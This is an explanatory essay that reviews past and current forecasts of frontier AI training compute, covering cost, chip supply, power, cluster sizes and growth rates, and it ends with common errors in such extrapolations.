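In 2018, OpenAI wrote in *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* that cost would eventually limit how many chips developers could use and physics would limit how efficient each chip could be. It still expected training compute to keep doubling every 3.4 months for several more years, because the hardware for the largest runs cost only a few million dollars and the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware.

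Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, worked out how many years. Training compute was growing about tenfold a year, while the cost of a given amount of computation fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years. The largest experiment would therefore become ten times as expensive every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (A slip in the conversion makes these intervals 7–9% too long, which hardly matters.) Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million and then asked who could pay for its successors:

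- A technology company could perhaps spend $20 billion on one experiment, about what Amazon or Google spent on research and development in a year. The trend would reach that in 3.5 to 4.5 years.
- The US government could perhaps spend $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, as it did on the Manhattan Project. That would take five to six years.
- New hardware that made computation another 1,000 times cheaper would add three or four years.

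Hence the trend could last between 3.5 and 10 years at most.

Four years later, Lohn and Musser extended the same trend in a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They calculated that a single model would cost more than US GDP by June 2026, or by May 2027 if compute per dollar doubled every two years. They also compared the trend with the supply of chips, assuming that 35 million AI processors a year reached data centres, which was probably several times too many. Even so, by the end of 2025 one model would have needed all of them, running for three years. If the supply figure were wrong by a factor of ten, that date would move by only a year.

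Cost did not end the growth in training compute, but growth was slower than CSET had assumed. If compute had doubled every 3.5 months from AlphaGo Zero onward, it would have reached about 10³¹ FLOP by July 2025, some 30,000 times as much as Grok 4 used. Growth had already slowed when CSET published, as Lyzhov had pointed out in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*.

The reasoning was sound, since no budget could have kept up with a 3.4-month doubling. Carey called his dates upper bounds. CSET suspected that the slowdown had begun, because GPT-3 lay below the trend line and even a model with a trillion weights would have been a year behind it in October 2021. It expected growth to slow rather than stop. But it wrongly expected progress to depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute, and it thought OpenAI had turned from training a bigger model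 to adapting GPT-3. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, OpenAI pre-trained GPT-4 that same year on about 24,000 A100s. By mid-2025 the largest known run used 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3.

Carey's method is still useful with a slower trend. With growth of 4.17× a year and his other numbers unchanged, the cost of the largest experiment would reach $20 billion sometime between 2024 and 2027, and $200 billion between 2026 and 2030. His ceiling for companies now looks too low, because he based it on research budgets of about $20 billion a year, and by July 2026 Wall Street expected AI capital spending of $730 billion for the year.

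### The extrapolation to 2030 and the sites of 2026

Pilz and colleagues started from Colossus in March 2025 and extended their growth rates for leading clusters:

| June | H100-equivalents | Chips | Power | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 500,000 | 300,000 | 0.6 GW | $14 billion |
| 2027 | 1 million | 500,000 | 1 GW | $25 billion |
| 2028 | 3 million | 800,000 | 2 GW | $50 billion |
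| 2029 | 8 million | 1.3 million | 5 GW | $100 billion |
| 2030 | 20 million | 2 million | 9 GW | $200 billion |

The first row can already be compared with real sites. In Epoch AI's series, the record holder in late May 2026 was Meta's Prometheus with 760,000 H100-equivalents, and New Carlisle was due to reach 820,000 in June. That is about one and a half times the forecast. Much of the difference is rounding, because 200,000 H100s growing 2.5× a year for fifteen months make about 630,000. The largest sites were then only about three months ahead of the trend. (Pilz and colleagues count H100-equivalents at 16 bits here and Epoch AI at 8, which probably matters little for these chips.)

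The forecast for the number of chips was much less accurate. New Carlisle's 820,000 H100-equivalents are about 1.2 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, four times the 300,000 in the table. The same capacity would have required about 330,000 B300s. The extrapolated total was therefore nearly right, but the chip count and performance per chip behind it were right only for some kinds of chip.

The only evidence for later years is companies' plans. Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, more than the table's figure for that date, but companies often finish such projects late.

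In the 2030 row, each chip has to be ten times as fast as an H100 at 16 bits. Rubin is four times as fast, and Rubin Ultra should be about eight times as fast if it doubles Rubin's 16-bit speed as well as its 4-bit speed. So the forecast for 2030 is plausible, partly because the industry counts a package with four dies as one chip.

Pilz and colleagues thought that companies could get the chips and the money. The data centre would add about $90 billion to the $200 billion cost of hardware. They projected that 7.4 to 144 million chips would be produced in 2030, so two million chips would be between 1% and 27% of that year's production. The low end of the production range is already out of date, since the five largest designers sold about 10 million chips in the year to September 2025. They were more worried about power, because the system would need 9 gigawatts, the output of about nine nuclear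 reactors, and no industrial site uses close to that much. They therefore expected companies to split training between sites.

A cluster of that size would reach 2 × 10²² FLOP/s at 16 bits. At 40% utilisation it could perform 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, or 2 × 10²⁹ in nine months. The 100-day figure matches the projection that starts from Grok 4 and caps training time at the economic limit. The nine-month figure is nearly three times as high, mainly because per-chip performance grew faster in leading clusters than in Epoch AI's sample of training runs.

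Training compute is harder to check than the size of data centres. There seem to be no public estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026, and Josh You of Epoch AI describes the data as limited from early 2025 onwards. A forecast that starts from Grok 4 could therefore already be several times too low without anyone outside the companies knowing.

### Limits, production and market share

Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* instead estimated the largest training run that power, chip manufacturing, data, and delays in moving data between chips would each allow in 2030, and looked for the lowest of the four. For chips alone, the central estimate is 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, with a range of 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents, or 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. For data, the study estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words of unique text, that this would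 grow by half by 2030, and that images, video and audio might triple the supply.

*Can AI scaling continue through 2030* forecasts that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP will likely be feasible by 2030, with power as the first constraint and chip manufacturing as the second. It leaves open whether anybody will pay for them. If all the trends since 2018 continued, the largest run would reach that size in early 2030. If training time stayed at its 2025 level, it would take until mid-2032, and if growth in chip numbers also halved, until 2035. If growth came only from better chips, it would take until the 2040s.

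The range for chips still looks reasonable. The world had about 33 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026. If the stock grows 2.5× a year, it will reach 1.3 billion by mid-2030, and if it grows 1.8× a year, about 350 million. A developer with 15% of the total would have 190 million at the faster rate or 52 million at the slower one, though it would need some of them to serve users and run experiments.

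Dean's forecast begins with production. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimated the compute behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses human researchers by the end of 2027. He multiplied growth in chip production, 1.65× a year, by growth in chip efficiency, 1.35×, and got about 2.25× a year for the world's stock. The leading company's share of that stock grows another 1.5× a year:

1.65 × 1.35 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4× a year

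On a log scale, 41% of the leading company's growth comes from making more chips, 25% from better chips and 34% from taking a larger share of the world's supply.

Dean defines efficiency as speed per square millimetre and production as the total area of silicon. A larger die or a second die in the package therefore counts only as production, even though it makes the chip faster. He expected Rubin to be six times as fast as the H100 at 16 bits, with 2.4 times as much silicon. It turned out to be four times as fast with twice as much silicon, so speed per square millimetre doubled instead of rising 2.5-fold.

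To get from the stock to a training run, Dean multiplies by the leader's share and by the part of its chips that it uses for training. For a model that trains from July 2025 to February 2026, the numbers are

18 million × 9% × 40% ≈ 650,000 H100-equivalents

650,000 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 30% × 8 months ≈ 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP

The scenario's next model finishes training in March 2027 and uses 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If training compute grew 5× a year from Grok 4's level, it would reach only about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then.

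So far the world's stock of AI chips has grown a little faster than Dean expected. He forecast 18 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that designers had sold about 21 million by then. His forecast was less accurate about supply constraints. He thought wafers were very unlikely to limit production before 2028, after which they would slow production growth from 1.65× to about 1.25× a year. But wafers are already scarce in 2026, and AI chips take nearly 60% of TSMC's 3 nanometre wafers.

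*Slowdown After 2028* compares the largest training systems. GPT-4's 24,000 A100s had a peak of 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2022. The Abilene site was expected to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, with a peak of about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. That is about 160-fold growth in four years, or 3.55× a year, and about 58% of it comes from more chips. Such a system could pre-train a model with about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times Grok 4's training compute.

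### How growth could slow

Most of these forecasts expect growth to slow at some point, for several different reasons. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* starts with investors. Nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so investors prefer to put in money step by step and see how each generation of products sells. But larger steps take longer to build:

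| What a developer has to do | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

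Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2× a year. At that rate it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but longer waits would delay this to about 2035. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes less than two tenfold steps, and waiting an extra year on the first and two on the second would add only about three years, so the five-year estimate presumably assumes smaller steps. The size of the delay is also uncertain because later in the same article, Epoch AI puts the effect at eight months per tenfold increase and says it might be only four.

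The slowdown hadn't appeared by 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, three times as much as in 2025. The article on lead times projected that Hyperion would be running in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI's later data give early 2028 as the date for at least part of it. These facts don't refute the argument for a slowdown, which is mainly about much larger future investments.

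A single developer's compute can also grow faster than the world's total only until that developer uses all of it. According to Josh You's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start with 20% and grow 4× a year while the world's total grows 3×, their share will double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. If the total grows 2.5× a year instead, they will use all of it in less than three and a half years. After that, they could grow only as fast as chip production. For them to keep growing 4× a year, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Josh You thinks this would be possible only if AI were dramatically accelerating economic growth.

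Developers can also increase the number of chips in a single training run by giving training a larger share of their compute. Epoch AI thought that this could keep training compute growing 5× a year for another one or two years after growth in developers' total compute slowed. The largest run can therefore keep growing for a while after growth in the world's supply of compute has slowed, and then slow more abruptly.

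Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* describes the slowdown in terms of power, projecting that the world's AI data centres will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to 370 by 2031, or roughly 1.65× a year. If energy efficiency improves 1.3× to 1.4× a year, computing capacity would grow between 2.1× and 2.3× a year. The machines that print the finest circuits could in theory produce enough chips for 780 to 870 gigawatts by then, so they don't limit this forecast. Memory is one of the tighter constraints it names.

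### From compute to a date for a capability

Forecasters can't tell from these growth rates alone when AI will be able to do a particular task. They need a second model for that, and it usually contributes more of the uncertainty than the model of compute growth.

Carey compared training runs with the human brain. If simulating a brain takes 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, the median of the estimates he used, then simulating one for eighteen years takes

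10¹⁸ × 18 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The old trend would have passed this milestone in early 2021. Grok 4 came very close to it in July 2025. But estimates of the brain's computation ranged from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ FLOP per second, so developers had passed the milestone before 2018 on the low estimates and won't for decades on the high ones. Carey also stressed that the comparison assumes a learning algorithm as efficient as a human's. AlphaGo Zero played about 2.5 million games before it became superhuman. At an hour per game, a person would need nearly 300 years of nonstop play to match that. Simulating a brain for that long takes 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which the largest run would reach in late 2027 if all three trends continued.

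Epoch AI's 2024 study uses a looser comparison, in which a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be as large a step beyond GPT-4 as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. This gives some idea of the size of the change, but not of what such a model could do. Even an accurate forecast of capability may not show when its effects will arrive. For example, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, any drug approved by 2030 through the usual clinical trials is already in development, however good AI becomes at designing new ones.

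Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, offer an explicit formula. They use a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in the time it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled every seven months. They assume that the horizon depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms A, and that A improves through experiments, which need compute E:

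dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The constant β measures how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ how much extra compute speeds up the search. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to E^λ / A^β. It can stay constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

If training and experiments each keep a constant share of a company's research compute, the compute used for each grows at the same rate as the total. The growth rate of the time horizon is then proportional to the growth rate of research compute. Halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of the time horizon, because a shortage of compute slows algorithmic progress as well as training.

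OpenAI's research compute and the time horizon of its models have grown at nearly the same rate, about 3.3× a year. If compute growth halved on a log scale, to 1.8× a year, the horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven. Whitfill and colleagues based a forecast on OpenAI's own spending plans, in which growth slows after about 2028, and found that models would reach a horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. If the models must succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after compute growth slows.

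To test the model, they compared different sizes of two model families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. On logarithmic scales, the horizon should rise in a straight line with compute, with the same slope in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation, or 95% after correcting for models whose balance of size and training data wasn't the most efficient. However, the test covered only two families, and the line flattened somewhat at the top. The constant seven-month doubling time also looks doubtful. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, although METR later lowered some recent values by up to 20%. The public data on training compute show no speedup nearly as large.

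Whitfill and colleagues disagree with *AI 2027* mainly about whether researchers or compute limit algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute is the limit, which rules out AI systems speeding up their own development without more compute. In Dean's forecast, training compute hardly accelerates after March 2027, with each later model adding about 10²⁸ FLOP to the 2 × 10²⁸ already used. But AI research speeds up from 4 times its normal pace to 2,000 times within the year, because AI systems do the research. Dean still expects experiments to become a bottleneck, and he raises their share of the leading company's compute from 4% in 2024 to 35% in late 2027. His capability dates come from *AI 2027*, not from his compute figures. A slowdown in chip production would delay these dates only a little if *AI 2027* is right about AI research, but by years if Whitfill and colleagues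 are right.

### Common errors

The simplest mistake is to apply Moore's law to total compute. Doubling every two years gives 5.7-fold growth in five years, compared with 640-fold if all three trends continue. The Moore's law forecast is roughly right only for a developer who never buys more chips than before or trains for longer.

Readers can just as easily mistake H100-equivalents for a count of chips, and the error grows every year because each new chip equals more H100s. In Pilz and colleagues' figures for 2030, the leading cluster has 20 million H100-equivalents but 2 million chips. Someone who used the first number to plan factories or shipments would plan for ten times as many chips as needed.

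Forecasters can also count better chips twice. The growth of about 2.5× a year in newly sold capacity already includes the improvement in each chip. Multiplying it by 1.41× for faster chips gives 3.5× a year, which makes the forecast 5.6 times too high after five years. They make the same mistake when they multiply spending by performance per dollar and then by performance per chip.

The growth rates of installed compute and annual sales differ most when sales growth changes. The world added about 20 million H100-equivalents in the year to mid-2026. If spending on chips stayed at that year's level and performance per dollar kept rising 1.49× a year, buyers would add 30 million in the next year, then 44, 66 and 99 million. The installed stock would grow 1.9× in the first year, even though sales grew only 1.49×. Over four years it would rise from 33 million to about 270 million, or 8-fold.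 Extrapolating the first year's 1.9× would give 13-fold growth.

Extending a temporary rise in spending distorts forecasts in a similar way. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* gives growth of 3.3× a year, a figure that includes the surge of 2023. After five years, that rate yields four times as much compute as the 2.5× a year that Epoch AI found for sales since 2024. Extending revenue growth can mislead in the same way. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, report that Anthropic more than tripled its annualised revenue in the first quarter of 2026. Tripling every quarter would turn $30 billion in the spring of 2026 into $2.4 trillion a year later.

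A temporary lull can mislead forecasters just as badly. Between 2018 and 2021, the compute of the largest runs less than doubled. A forecaster who extended that pace from GPT-3 would have predicted a largest run of at most about 10²⁴ FLOP for July 2025, but Grok 4 used 500 times as much.
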